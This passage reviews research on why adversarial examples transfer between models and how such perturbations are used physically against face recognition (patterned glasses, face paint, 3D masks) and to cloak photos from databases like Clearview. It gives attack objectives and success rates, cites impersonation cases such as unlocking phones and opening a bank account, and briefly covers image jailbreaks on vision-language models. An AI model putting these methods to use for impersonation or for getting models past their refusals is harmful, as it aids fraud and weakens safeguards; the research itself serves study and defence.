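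Suppose the scaled gradient for one pixel value is +3, +2 and −1 in three successive rounds. An attack without momentum raises the value twice and then lowers it. Adding momentum with μ = 1 makes the running totals 3, 5 and 4, so the attack raises the value all three times, despite the −1, which may reflect a local quirk of the surrogate.

In one of Dong's tests, the surrogate was an image classifier called Inception v3 and the target was its successor, Inception v4. The single-step attack misled the target 28% of the time, the ordinary many-step attack 23% and MI-FGSM 49%. Both many-step attacks fooled the surrogate every time. Against three networks trained to withstand transferred attacks, MI-FGSM from the same surrogate succeeded only 8% to 15% of the time, still about twice the rate of the ordinary many-step attack.

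Dong's group also combined momentum with ensembles. They found it better to average the models' raw scores than their probabilities or losses, and they won both the targeted and the untargeted attack contest at a leading machine-learning conference in 2017. A person who wants to dodge face recognition could similarly minimise the average similarity over K surrogate recognisers:

minimise (1/K) Σₖ cos(Eₖ(x + δ), Eₖ(r))

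Xie and others added random resizing in 2018. In some rounds, their attack resizes the picture by a random amount and pads the edges before calculating the gradient. This favours patterns that work at many sizes over those that work at only one. Resizing can also mislead researchers, because models that shrink photographs on the same pixel grid may appear to share a weakness when they share only that resizing step.

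### Aligned gradients and shared features

Transfer between simple models is unsurprising. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) shows two logistic regressions, trained on separate sets of digits to tell 3s from 7s, that ended up with similar weights. A perturbation that pushes against one model's weights therefore pushes against the other's too. Goodfellow's group had explained transfer between deep networks in much the same way. But Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their ImageNet networks were almost at right angles to each other for most pictures.

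Demontis and others (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, broke the problem into three parts. Let s be the surrogate's gradient at the original picture and g the target's. An attacker who limits the overall size of the change to ε adds δ = ε · s/‖s‖. If ε is small, the target's loss rises by approximately

δ · g = ε · ‖g‖ · cos(s, g)

A white-box attacker would gain ε · ‖g‖, so the cosine, or gradient alignment, is the share of that gain that carries over. The length ‖g‖ measures the target's sensitivity, since a model whose loss changes steeply is easier to fool from any surrogate. The third part is the complexity of the surrogate. The loss of a very flexible surrogate can fluctuate sharply, which makes its gradient an unreliable guide to other models' gradients. Demontis's group found that perturbations from simpler surrogates often transferred better.

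The cosine does not need to be large. In a space with one dimension for every value in a 224 × 224 colour picture, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.003. A cosine of 0.05 would be far above chance, even though it would look like zero in most tables. Black-box attackers can also waste much of their perturbation, because they are commonly allowed larger changes than a white-box attack needs. Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack needed to change pixel values by only about one step out of 255 to get some wrong label, while transfer studies commonly allow 16 steps. So the near-right angles Liu measured rule out nearly identical weights, but they probably don't rule out a weak alignment that is enough for an untargeted attack.

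To explain this alignment, Ilyas, Santurkar and others looked to the training data in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They argued that photographs contain "non-robust features", patterns that predict the correct label but that people do not use. A small perturbation can change these patterns. An example might be a faint texture that is more common in pictures of cats than in pictures of dogs.

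To test this, they took a photograph, say of a dog, and perturbed it until a network labelled it "cat". They put the altered picture, which still looked like a dog, in a new training set with the label "cat". They did the same with the rest of the collection, choosing the wrong labels at random, so the pictures in the new set looked mislabelled to a person. A fresh network trained on this set alone classified ordinary photographs correctly far more often than chance.

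The new network had seen recognisable cats labelled "cat" only by accident. It must have learned about cats from the perturbations, so these must contain patterns that real cat photographs also have. In a harder version, the researchers gave each class a single wrong label, so every dog, for example, got the same one. Learning from the visible content would now lead the network to the wrong answer, but it still did better than chance on ordinary photographs.

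If this is right, two models trained on similar photographs learn many of the same patterns, and a perturbation that adds the patterns for "cat" fools both. Shared patterns can't explain every adversarial example, though. In Liu's map of the anemone fish, one network mislabeled a small area in the middle of the region it otherwise classified correctly. The other four networks did not mislabel that area, so an adversarial example inside it fools only the first network.

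### Too many features in too few dimensions

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, explain transfer by how a network stores what it has learned. A layer represents each feature, such as "has fur", as a direction in a space. If there are more features than dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, and researchers say the features are in superposition. The network's reading of feature j is then

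reading of j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i

where aᵢ is the strength of feature i and vᵢ is its direction. If two directions of length 1 are 60 degrees apart, their product is 0.5, so one unit of the first feature also adds half a unit to the reading of the second. On ordinary inputs this interference stays small, because few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many of them slightly, in a combination that ordinary inputs never produce.

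The group built a small artificial task in which every input value was evidence for one class and the correct answer was the class with the most evidence. The researchers could therefore recalculate the true answer after any change and count only cases in which the network became wrong. In the simplest version, the network had to compress seven classes into two dimensions. The group calculated the best perturbation from the directions alone. In tests with 6 to 90 classes, the perturbations PGD found closely matched it, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

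They then trained networks from different random starting points and changed how often the classes' evidence appeared together:

- With a cyclic pattern across all classes, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.
- When the classes were linked only in pairs, the arrangements matched in part and 33% of attacks transferred.
- When the evidence was independent, the arrangements were largely arbitrary and 5% of attacks transferred.

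This is unusually clear causal evidence, because the researchers changed the data and saw both the arrangement and the transfer rate change. But these percentages come from very small networks. The group also tested whether interference predicts which classes a perturbation affects in real image classifiers. The correlation between predicted and observed effects was 0.89 in networks that squeezed ten classes into two dimensions, but only 0.16 in networks with ten dimensions. Stevinson's group therefore argues that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but that networks can also be vulnerable for other reasons.

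### Changes to the input and changes inside the network

In Stevinson's analysis, rotating all of a network's internal directions together does not change the best perturbation of the input. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built a general account of transfer on a similar observation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They wanted to explain why altered images often fool several image classifiers, while two earlier studies had failed to transfer image "jailbreaks" between vision-language models. These jailbreaks are images that get a model to give answers its developer trained it to refuse. They propose that attacks on the input can transfer, but attacks on a model's internal representation transfer only if the two models arrange their representations similarly.

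Their proof uses two networks that always give the same output. The first turns an input x into a representation φ(x), a list of H numbers, and multiplies it by weights w:

f(x) = w · φ(x)

The second transforms the representation with an invertible matrix Q and adjusts its weights to compensate:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x), w̃ = Qᵀw

f̃(x) = w̃ · φ̃(x) = wᵀQQ⁻¹φ(x) = w · φ(x) = f(x)

Suppose an attacker adds δ to the input x. The two functions agree on every input, including x + δ, so the attack has the same effect on both.

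Now suppose the attacker instead adds r to the representation. The first network's output changes by w · r. The second network's output changes by

w̃ · r = (Qᵀw) · r = w · (Qr)

These changes are equal for every possible r only if Qᵀw = w, meaning that the transformation leaves the weights unchanged. For example, in two dimensions, if w = (1, 0) and r = (1, 0), the first output rises by 1. If Q is a quarter turn, Qr = (0, 1) and the second output doesn't change.

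If Q is a random rotation, the effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the first, averages zero and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The fraction's typical size is about √(2/(πH)), which is 3.5% for a representation of 512 numbers (H = 512). At that size, the chance that the fraction reaches 20% in either direction is below one in 10,000.

The first half of the proof is true almost by definition, since two networks that agree on every input must also agree on altered inputs. Real models agree on most ordinary photographs but can differ on perturbed ones, and a transfer test measures whether they do. Gupta's group also acknowledges that real networks can differ by more than a random rotation. The second half of the proof is more informative because it shows how little two models with identical behaviour need to share internally.

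The group then trained ten ResNet18 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. All reached about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Using between one and seven of the networks as surrogates, the researchers computed a single perturbation to make the networks assign 20 pictures from one class to another. When they added it to the pictures, it worked almost as well on the remaining networks as on the surrogates. When they computed and added a perturbation at an internal layer, it fooled the surrogates but rarely the others. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks had not yet diverged much there.

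Using more surrogates made no clear difference, unlike in Liu's tests, where the networks had different designs. The perturbation budgets were also large, from 0.25 to 1. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, even the smallest budget would allow a pixel value to change by about 64 steps out of 255.

The group used language models to test the condition about alignment. They computed internal perturbations for one model and inserted them into others with representations of the same size. The perturbations almost never worked between independently developed models, whose representations had an average cosine similarity below 0.05. They transferred well among 13 versions of one Llama model that the group had trained a little further on different data, where the similarity was above 0.9.

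In the last tests, Gupta's group computed a string of text on two vision-language models and tried it on 14 others. Success rates ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the models used the same underlying language model. Images first pass through an encoder, which turns them into numbers, and then a projector, which converts those numbers into a form the language model can process. The group found that no two models had similar representations of images just after the projector. When the group instead computed perturbations directly on the projector's output, the attacks transferred.

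They conclude that an image acts on such a model like an internal perturbation. This stretches their own definition, because pixels are inputs, and in the proof every change to an input transfers. If pixel changes fail to transfer, the models must respond differently to pixels, which the proof excludes. The finding about the projector is more useful because it shows where the models differ, although an attacker who can only submit a picture cannot skip the projector. The failure is also not universal, since other researchers have reported image attacks that transfer between assistants.

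An attack on face recognition uses an embedding to compute a perturbation, then applies it to the photograph. The perturbation transfers to a second recogniser if the same change in pixels lowers the similarity score between the two faces in both systems. The recognisers' embeddings do not have to be aligned, because each system compares faces within its own space, and any rotation Q of that space leaves cosine similarity unchanged: cos(Qa, Qb) = cos(a, b).

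### Robust models as surrogates and targets

Adversarial training, in which a model learns from adversarial examples as well as or instead of ordinary ones, makes the model harder to fool directly. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that it also makes the model a better surrogate. They trained 36 network designs this way and compared them with standard versions. For the transfer test, they used eight surrogates, sixteen larger targets and 2,000 photographs, with ε = 16. The targets' average accuracy on the altered pictures was as follows, with lower figures meaning stronger transfer:

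| Surrogate | Standard targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Awad's group suggests that robust models rely on features that other models also use. In a picture of an ostrich, the robust version of one network relied mostly on the head, body and legs, while the standard version relied more on feather texture and patches of background.

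The low figure of 13.2% comes from robust models that had trained against a budget of only 2, an eighth of the budget used in the test. They also classified only 50% to 72% of unaltered photographs correctly, so part of the error was there before the attack. Neither fact explains the difference within a column, where the targets were the same and only the surrogates changed.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, object to testing transfer at ε = 16, because a perturbation that large may damage a picture so much that many models fail on it for unrelated reasons. They therefore counted only photographs that every system had classified correctly beforehand, and preferred a budget of ε = 4. At the smaller budget, the average success rate of the best of seven attacks using a standard surrogate fell from 72% to 14%.

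The choice of surrogate strongly affected transfer at the larger budget. With a standard surrogate, plain PGD misled other standard networks 6% of the time. With a robust surrogate, it misled standard networks 78.5% of the time. Using the same network design helped little. With ε = 4, PGD attacks between a standard and a robust version of the same network succeeded 0.4% of the time in one direction and 5.6% in the other.

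Wang's group also reports that robust models share weaknesses, so breaking one exposes the others. Their measurements show that robust classifiers, unlike standard ones, are sensitive in overlapping parts of a picture, but the practical effect is small so far. At ε = 4, PGD transferred between robust classifiers 5.8% of the time on average, whereas it succeeded 14% to 42% of the time when it attacked them directly.

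The result is much stronger for purifiers, programs that try to clean perturbations from a picture before a classifier sees it, for example by blurring the picture or redrawing it with an image generator. Perturbations computed through one generator-based purifier fooled systems with eight other purifiers, and one with none, 80% of the time on average. But all these systems used the same classifier, and the attacker had full access to it. Success also depended on the surrogate purifier. Against one generator-based purifier, the attack succeeded 64% of the time when the surrogate was also a generator and 7% when it was a simple blur.

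### What two models need to share

Most transfer tests use a handful of models that differ in many ways at once. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, separated some of these differences. They trained 60 detectors of fake face images, one for each combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. Half the networks had first learned to recognise faces, and half to classify ImageNet photographs. They then altered 2,000 fake images, with ε = 8, to make the detectors accept them as authentic.

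They used two attacks. AutoAttack is a standard collection of attack methods. The other was a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack that applied slight random rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise while computing the perturbation. The table gives the increase in transfer, in percentage points, when surrogate and target shared one characteristic and the researchers held the other relevant ones fixed:

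| Shared characteristic | AutoAttack | Attack with random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact network design | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Fake images used in training | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad type of network | 3.7 | 7.1 |

The attack with random changes also transferred better overall, 19.5% against 7.2%. That fits the reasoning behind random resizing, but the two attacks differed in other ways. The detectors were not very good outside the kind of fake they had trained on. The group also trained each combination only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

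These averages can make a target look safer than it is. Mamede's group also counted an image as a success if either attack, using any allowed surrogate, produced a version that fooled the target. The success rate rose to 64.5%, even though they excluded surrogates with the target's design or its complete set of fake training images. An attacker with many attempts can approach that rate. Someone who posts a single altered portrait has to choose one version in advance, so the lower averages are a better guide for them.

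### Which explanations compete

Gradient alignment is compatible with all the other accounts because it measures how much two models have in common without specifying where the similarity comes from. Gupta's distinction is also compatible with them, since it concerns where the attacker intervenes.

The non-robust features and superposition accounts disagree about why a pattern is fragile. In the first, the fragility belongs to the pattern itself, so any model that relies on it is vulnerable. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature can be fragile in one network and robust in another, depending on how its direction lies relative to those of other features. Neither account's main experiment rules out the other account. In Stevinson's artificial task, all the input was genuine evidence, with no hidden textures to exploit, so the disappearance of attacks without superposition can't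 be extended to photographs that do have such textures. The mislabelled pictures show that perturbations contain real information about a class, however the network stores it. Both causes could easily operate in the same model.

Non-robust features alone do not easily explain the results on robust models. Adversarial training should discourage a network from using such features, yet robust networks were the better surrogates at ε = 16. Either models also share weaknesses in the features people can see, as Awad's group believes, or a budget of 16 is enough to damage those features for every model, as Wang's group suspects. The weak transfer between robust classifiers at ε = 4 favours Wang's explanation but does not rule out Awad's.

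## Printed glasses and painted faces against face recognition

A person standing in front of a camera cannot edit the picture it takes, so they have to wear the perturbation. Measurements in *Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) show that a faint perturbation would survive printing poorly. When the researchers edited photographs directly, an average change of 1.7 per pixel was enough to make a face recogniser name the wrong person every time. Printing and scanning a perturbation introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, more than 13 times as much.

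They therefore limited the changes to the front of a pair of glasses, about 6.5% of the face image, but let the colours there change freely. To impersonate a person t, they looked for the colouring δ that would

minimise Σₓ loss(θ, x + δ, t) + λ₁ · TV(δ) + λ₂ · NPS(δ)

The first term sums the loss for the target over several photographs x of the wearer, so that the pattern does not depend on one pose or expression. For dodging, the attacker instead maximises the loss for the wearer's own name. The other two terms account for the camera and the printer, with weights λ₁ and λ₂.

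TV, the total variation, measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours:

TV(δ) = Σ √((δᵢ,ⱼ − δᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (δᵢ,ⱼ − δᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²)

Cameras reproduce abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels poorly, so a smooth pattern is more likely to survive. It also looks more natural. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that the printer can't produce. For a pixel of colour c, with P the set of printable colours,

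NPS(c) = Π |c − p|, multiplied over all p in P

The product is zero if c is printable and large if c is far from every printable colour. The score for the whole pattern is the sum of these products over its pixels.

### Three wearers in a windowless room

Three members of the group wore the frames. They had full access to two recognition networks, one trained on 10 people and the other on 143, with the wearers among them. Each wearer stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without exterior windows, kept a neutral expression and moved their head only slightly.

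In five of the six dodging tests, the network misidentified the wearer in at least 97% of the photographs. In the sixth, the ordinary frames failed completely, but larger frames covering 10% of the image worked 80% of the time. The group suspected that this network associated glasses with the wearer, who was the only person in its training set to wear them.

Impersonation depended heavily on who was imitating whom. The last column of the table counts only photographs in which the network gave the target a probability above a threshold of 0.85 or 0.90, as a cautious operator might require:

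| People the network knew | Target | Success rate | With a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Milla Jovovich | 88% | 48% |
| 10 | Another wearer | 88% | 75% |
| 10 | Clive Owen | 16% | 0% |
| 143 | John Malkovich | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Carson Daly | 100% | 100% |
| 143 | Colin Powell | 16% | 0% |

Sharif's group suggested that a success rate of one in six might be enough to get through a door that allows unlimited attempts. But the threshold reduced both rates to zero, so more attempts would probably not have helped.

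Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2018), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, repeated the tests with wider head movements and four networks. The 2016 method succeeded at dodging in 67% of video frames and at impersonation in 31%. A newer method, which trains a neural network to design the glasses, raised these rates to 97% and 70%. The group replaced some targets after a failed attempt, so the impersonation rate for randomly chosen pairs would be lower. The results were also white-box, and when the group showed the successful dodging footage to a different type of network, that network erred on only 20% to 52% of the frames.

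### Averaging over angle, light and printing

A physical pattern looks different in every frame, whereas a digital file reaches the recogniser exactly as the attacker saved it. Turning the head distorts the pattern, moving away from the camera leaves it covering fewer pixels, and lighting changes its colours. In the 2018 tests, turning the head by 10 degrees roughly halved the odds of success against one type of network. When the group left lighting out of the computation, one wearer's dodging rate under varying light fell from 88% to 40%.

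Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a general way to prepare for such changes, called expectation over transformation. Let A be one way in which the world might alter the object's appearance, such as a particular angle, distance and light. The attacker chooses the altered object x' to

maximise the average over A of [ log P(t | A(x')) − λ · d(A(x'), A(x)) ]

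P(t | A(x')) is the probability the classifier gives the target label t, d is the visible difference from the original object x, and λ sets how much that difference counts. The attacker can't calculate the average over every possible view, so at each step they draw a few dozen views at random and follow their average gradient. For 3D-printed objects, Athalye's group varied the camera distance, rotation, position, lighting and background, and added camera noise and errors in the printed colours.

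For someone who wants to dodge face recognition, the same idea gives

choose δ to minimise the average over A of cos(E(A(x + δ)), E(r))

Suppose the match threshold is 0.30. One pattern lowers the similarity to 0.05 from the front but only to 0.50 from the side, an average of 0.275. Another lowers it to 0.25 from both angles. The second pattern is much weaker from the front, but its average is lower and it keeps the similarity below the threshold from both angles.

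Athalye's group 3D-printed a turtle with a texture designed to make an ImageNet classifier label it "rifle". The classifier did so in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different viewpoints, gave another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in two. It also labelled a baseball "espresso", as intended, in 59 of 100 photographs. A perturbation has to be larger to work across a wider range of views, which tends to make it easier to notice.

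### One painted pattern for every face

Sharif's group computed a separate pattern for each person who physically wore the glasses. In digital tests in 2018, a shared set of ten designs let over 90% of people evade recognition, even though the group had not used their photographs to compute the designs. The group did not test these designs on real wearers. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues looked for a pattern that would work on any face and that an amateur could paint in five to ten minutes. They considered only stripes and chevrons, and used gradient descent to adjust the colours, width and angle to lower the similarity between photographs of the same person. This restriction excludes most possible patterns, but makes the result simple enough to paint. In simulation, small errors in colour, width or angle changed accuracy by less than one percentage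 point for most recognisers.

The group computed patterns on four recognisers and tested them on ten. To predict how the paint would look, they had GPT-5.2 redraw 92 photographs with each pattern on the face. They then painted three of the patterns on 20 volunteers and took 1,120 photographs, with and without paint, in five head positions and at two distances. The table shows how often the ten recognisers, on average, correctly matched photographs of the same person:

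| Pattern | Simulated faces | Real faces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Random | 88.0% | 94.9% |
| Stripes in a restricted set of colours | 69.3% | 82.8% |
| Best chevrons | 26.2% | 80.2% |

The best pattern was expected to prevent about three-quarters of the matches, but on real faces it prevented a fifth. Random paint prevented 5%, so optimising the pattern added about 15 percentage points.

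The simulation also predicted poorly which recognisers would fail. IResNet18 and IResNet100 matched only 17% and 12% of the simulated faces with the best chevron pattern, but 97% and 95% of real faces with the same pattern, more than any of the other recognisers. Borsukiewicz and colleagues say that the simulation generally ranked both patterns and recognisers correctly, which is true of the three painted patterns but not of these two recognisers. The paint worked best against two versions of FaceNet, an older design, which still matched about half of the photographs.

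The test conditions made recognition easier. The lighting was consistent, each person's photographs were all taken on one day, and the group had set the match thresholds using that day's unpainted pictures. The paint still moved similarity scores noticeably towards the threshold, so a stricter threshold would have caused more failures. Several participants could not unlock their phones with Face ID while painted, though the group gives no count. The group expects a larger effect in searches of huge databases but did not test this.

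Borsukiewicz's group, whose work the Luxembourg Army funded, acknowledges that covering the face would usually be simpler and give stronger anonymity, but sees face paint as a way to make mass surveillance more expensive.

### Tests on commercial cameras and phones

*From Pixels to Reality* (Leonenkova, Shumitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested dodging attacks on a commercial face-recognition camera whose software the researchers could not inspect. Five volunteers each held a phone near their mouth, and its screen showed a patch computed on three surrogate recognisers. With the best method, the camera failed to identify them correctly in 56% of trials, compared with 24% to 28% for patches from earlier methods. This is better evidence about deployed equipment than a test on a downloaded network, but it covers one camera and five people. Someone holding a bright screen to their face would also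 stand out.

*Special glasses make face recognition of 19 Android phones useless* (Kang, 2021) reports that RealAI, a Chinese company that grew out of Tsinghua University, impersonated phone owners in a 2021 demonstration. Its testers wore glasses with a pattern computed from the owner's photograph and unlocked 19 of 20 phones within 15 minutes, failing only with an iPhone 11. They also got past the face checks of some government and financial apps and opened a bank account online in the owner's name.

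It is hard to tell how much the computed pattern contributed, because some of RealAI's phones might also have opened with an ordinary printed photograph of the owner. In *Face Unlock on Many Android Phones Can Be Fooled by a Photo*, Taylor reports that the British consumer group Which? unlocked 133 of 208 phones this way in tests that began in October 2022. The bank account is stronger evidence of potential harm, but Kang does not give the number of attempts.

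### Being missed and being mistaken for someone else

Dodging protects the wearer only if it works in nearly every frame. In Sharif's 2018 tests, the newer glasses succeeded in 97% of the frames the group checked, about 75 from each video, so the network would still identify the wearer correctly in about two of those 75. Impersonation at a door is easier in this respect, because a single accepted frame may be enough.

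In Sharif's tests, whenever a dodge succeeded, the network identified the wearer as somebody else, because it always picked the most probable person on its list. Requiring a minimum probability for a match would turn many of these errors, but not necessarily all, into "no match". Sharif and colleagues noted that people who want privacy may prefer that the software find no face at all, so that nobody else is blamed. Patterns that hide the whole person from the software have a similar purpose.

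Impersonation attacks aim to make the system return someone else's name. In the RealAI demonstration, the bank would have had an account in the name of someone who never applied for it, and that person would have had to prove they hadn't opened it. At an automated border gate, a traveller with a stolen passport would need to look enough like its holder for the software to match them, and the record would then show that the holder had crossed the border.

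Sharif's group also described an attacker who makes surveillance systems in distant cities detect her at the same time. Such false sightings could confuse the police or support an alibi. The attacker could also impersonate someone else to make it look as if that person had been at the scene of a crime.

The frauds against ID.me did not rely on computed perturbations, and other known cases may not have either. *The Living Dead*, a 2023 talk at the Black Hat security conference, listed a 2019 case in which two men created 76 fake accounts at a local bank. It also showed an offer of software and lessons for fooling face checks with animated video, priced at $300. At that price, many fraudsters would have little reason to compute a pattern for a pair of glasses.

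### Liveness checks and human operators

Banks and phone makers try to stop impersonators with liveness checks, which test whether the camera is filming a real face instead of a photograph, screen or mask. Someone in printed glasses has an advantage because the camera still films mostly a living face, which can blink and turn on request. But the printed part is flat, which depth or infrared sensors can reveal.

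*Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* (2023) describes an attempt to overcome this with 3D-printed pieces worn over the eyes and nose. Pictures of the wearers passed four commercial liveness services in 41 to 48 of 50 cases. Complete devices with several sensors were harder to fool, so passing a liveness service does not guarantee entry. Two phones accepted the impostor in 23 of 50 and 6 of 10 cases, and two automated surveillance systems did so in 7 of 10 and 3 of 10. Overall, the attack on these devices succeeded about half the time, which is still far too often for a bank.

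Liveness software has improved, at least against ordinary forgeries. In 2023, NIST tested 82 algorithms against nine kinds of fake, including masks. The best caught most attempts, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric presentation attack detection shows maturity in NIST evaluation*, and combining several algorithms improved the results. ID Tech Wire's *Aware Outperforms in NIST's FATE Presentation Attack Program* reports that all 82 were tested on detecting impersonation but only 27 on detecting people who hide their identity, so developers apparently pay more attention to impersonation than to evasion.

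A human operator can simply ask the person to take off the glasses or wash their face. In 2018, Sharif and colleagues tested whether the glasses would arouse suspicion by showing 301 people pictures of glasses and asking which designs were real. Participants accepted 61% of the real designs, 45% of those from the newer method's physical tests and 34% of those from the 2016 method's. They saw only the glasses, not a person wearing them, and they were looking for computer-made patterns, so the results are weak evidence of what an airport officer would notice. Wei and colleagues found that even methods designed to be inconspicuous are supported mostly by argument, with little measurement of whether people notice them.

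Biometric Update's *T-Shirts have become a facial recognition threat* describes tests of shirts printed with ordinary photographs of faces, with no computed pattern. Three common face detectors found the printed face more than 99% of the time, and if the wearer covered or lowered their own face, a recogniser would probably identify the one on the shirt. An impostor can hide such a shirt under a jacket until they are out of an officer's sight and at the camera, and border authorities have already identified this as a risk. The researchers' countermeasure compares the position of each face with that of the body, and it detected every shirt in their collection.

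## Altered photographs against scraped face databases

Patterned glasses have no effect on photographs of their wearer that are already on the web. Clearview AI, a US company, copies such photographs and sells police forces and other government agencies a tool for searching them by face. 404 Media's *Facial Recognition Company Clearview Attempted to Buy Social Security Numbers and Mugshots* quotes the company as saying that its sources include news sites, mugshot sites and public social media.

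Clearview AI put its database at 40 billion images in November 2023 and 50 billion the following year, as Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images* reports. Biometric Update's company profile, *Clearview AI*, now gives more than 70 billion. One person may appear in many of these images. US Customs and Border Protection signed an agreement for access to Clearview in February 2026, according to ID Tech Wire's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection signs Clearview AI deal for tactical targeting* (2026). Kimery (2026), in *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition*, describes a prototype that could automatically research a person's background and associates after matching their face.

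The Alberta Court of Appeal found in December 2026 that Clearview AI had breached privacy law, and courts in Quebec and British Columbia made similar decisions earlier that year, according to Mach (2026), in *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law*. In Britain, Clearview is contesting a £7.5 million fine. The Court of Appeal scheduled three days of argument for October 2026 on the territorial scope of data protection law, according to Crane (2026), in *Six members of 11KBW in the Court of Appeal on territorial scope*. Clearview denies that its software monitors anyone's behaviour and argues that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. The campaign group Privacy International replies that working for foreign police does not exempt the company, according to Rijo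 (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*.

In the United States, a federal appeals court threw out a class settlement with Clearview because nobody representing the nationwide class had agreed to its "meager" benefits, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*. In *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech article on face search, Vlačihová calls the company a test of European enforcement that is so far going badly. Meanwhile, some people try to protect themselves by altering their photographs before posting them.

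### Fawkes and the wrong features

Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, designed a poisoning method for this purpose. They assumed that an operator collects photographs labelled with people's names and trains a model to recognise those people. Suppose Alice wants to post her photographs without helping such a model. With E(x) for the embedding of photograph x on a surrogate model, the method works as follows:

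1. The software picks some strangers at random from a public collection and averages the embeddings of each one's photographs. It then chooses a stranger whose average is far from all of Alice's pictures.
2. For each of Alice's photographs x, it takes a photograph v of that stranger and looks for the perturbation δ that would minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(v)‖. A limit on structural dissimilarity, a perceptual distance, keeps the visible change small.
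3. Alice posts only the altered versions and removes her name from pictures that other people have posted of her.

Her friends still see Alice in the altered photographs, but the operator's model learns to associate her name with features close to the stranger's. When a street camera later takes an ordinary picture of her, that picture's embedding is far from those features, so the model misidentifies her as whoever else is closest.

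This works only if somebody else is nearby. When Shan's group trained a model on just two people, it misidentified the protected person 68% of the time, and with more than six people the rate rose above 99%. As with the patterned glasses, the model may therefore misidentify Alice as a bystander.

In the group's first tests, the user and the operator used the same feature extractor. When the extractors differed, the perturbations moved the embeddings much less. The group then computed the perturbations on an adversarially trained surrogate, and protection returned to at least 95%. This agrees with what Awad and colleagues later found, that robust models make better surrogates.

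Shan and colleagues also tested three commercial services with 50 altered photographs of one member of the group, using 32 unaltered ones as searches. With an ordinary surrogate, the perturbations prevented every match on Microsoft Azure, 34% on Amazon Rekognition and none on Face++, a Chinese service. With the robust surrogate, they prevented every match on all three. This is impressive transfer, but the test covered one person and a very small database.

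Alice may not control every picture of herself. If more than 15% of her photographs in the training set were unaltered, protection fell below 39%. Shan and colleagues suggested that she open a second account under another name and fill it with pictures of someone else, altered so that their embeddings resemble her real one. Training then associates two names with similar embeddings. In their test, where the software had access to the operator's feature extractor, protection stayed above 87% as long as fewer than 31% of her own pictures were unaltered.

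### LowKey and the match itself

Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, objected that large face-search systems usually don't train on each person's photographs. They use a finished network to embed a gallery of named pictures, then compare each new picture, called a probe, with the gallery. LowKey therefore tries to move a gallery picture's embedding so far from the original that later probes of the same person no longer match it. In simplified form, it chooses the altered picture x' to

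maximise the average over i of [ ‖Eᵢ(A(x)) − Eᵢ(A(x'))‖² + ‖Eᵢ(A(x)) − Eᵢ(A(G(x')))‖² ] − α · LPIPS(x, x')

Here i runs over four surrogate recognisers. A is the usual detection, alignment and cropping. G is a slight blur, which favours smooth patterns over fine noise. The last term, weighted by α, penalises visible change. The blur also lets the optimisation start when a photograph serves as its own reference, because the first distance has no gradient at the unaltered picture but the second generally does.

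The group protected the gallery photographs of 100 people out of 530 and searched for them on two commercial services. Amazon's gallery also contained about a million pictures of other people. The table gives the share of searches that found the right person. "Top 50" counts a search as successful if the right person is among the 50 closest matches, which may be enough for police who work through a list of candidates.

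| Search | No protection | Fawkes | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, top 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft, first match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Fawkes did far worse in this test than in its creators' own. Cherepanova and colleagues used its public code at the highest setting, but with many more people and pictures. The top-50 result is especially damaging because Fawkes often kept the right person from ranking first but hardly ever kept them out of the top 50.

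LowKey's own results were much weaker on full-size photographs. In a test with ten people, its strongest setting still left the right person in Amazon's top 50 in 32.5% of searches, compared with 98.5% without protection. With a fifth as many steps, the rate was 94.5%. The researchers attribute the weaker protection to the detection, alignment and resizing inside commercial systems, which change a large picture more than a small one. Posting fewer photographs also helped. With five per person in the gallery instead of about 17, the strongest setting's rate fell from 32.5% to 11%, presumably because each extra picture gives the system another chance of a match.

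Saving the altered pictures as JPEG files, which discards fine detail, raised Amazon's top-50 rate only slightly in the main test, from 2.4% to 3.8%. Shan's group also found that compression weakened Fawkes, but compression reduced the model's accuracy on other people even more, so an operator would gain little by compressing every picture.

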